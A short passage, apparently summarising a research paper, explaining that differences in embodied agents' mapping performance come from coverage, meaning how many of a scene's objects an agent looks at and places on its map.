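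The paper attributes the difference to coverage, the share of the scene's objects that the agent had placed on its map. Coverage depends on where the agent looks, so a weaker model can accurately map the objects it found and still fail because it never looked at the others. The gap between strong and weak explorers could widen in denser scenes, which have more objects to find.
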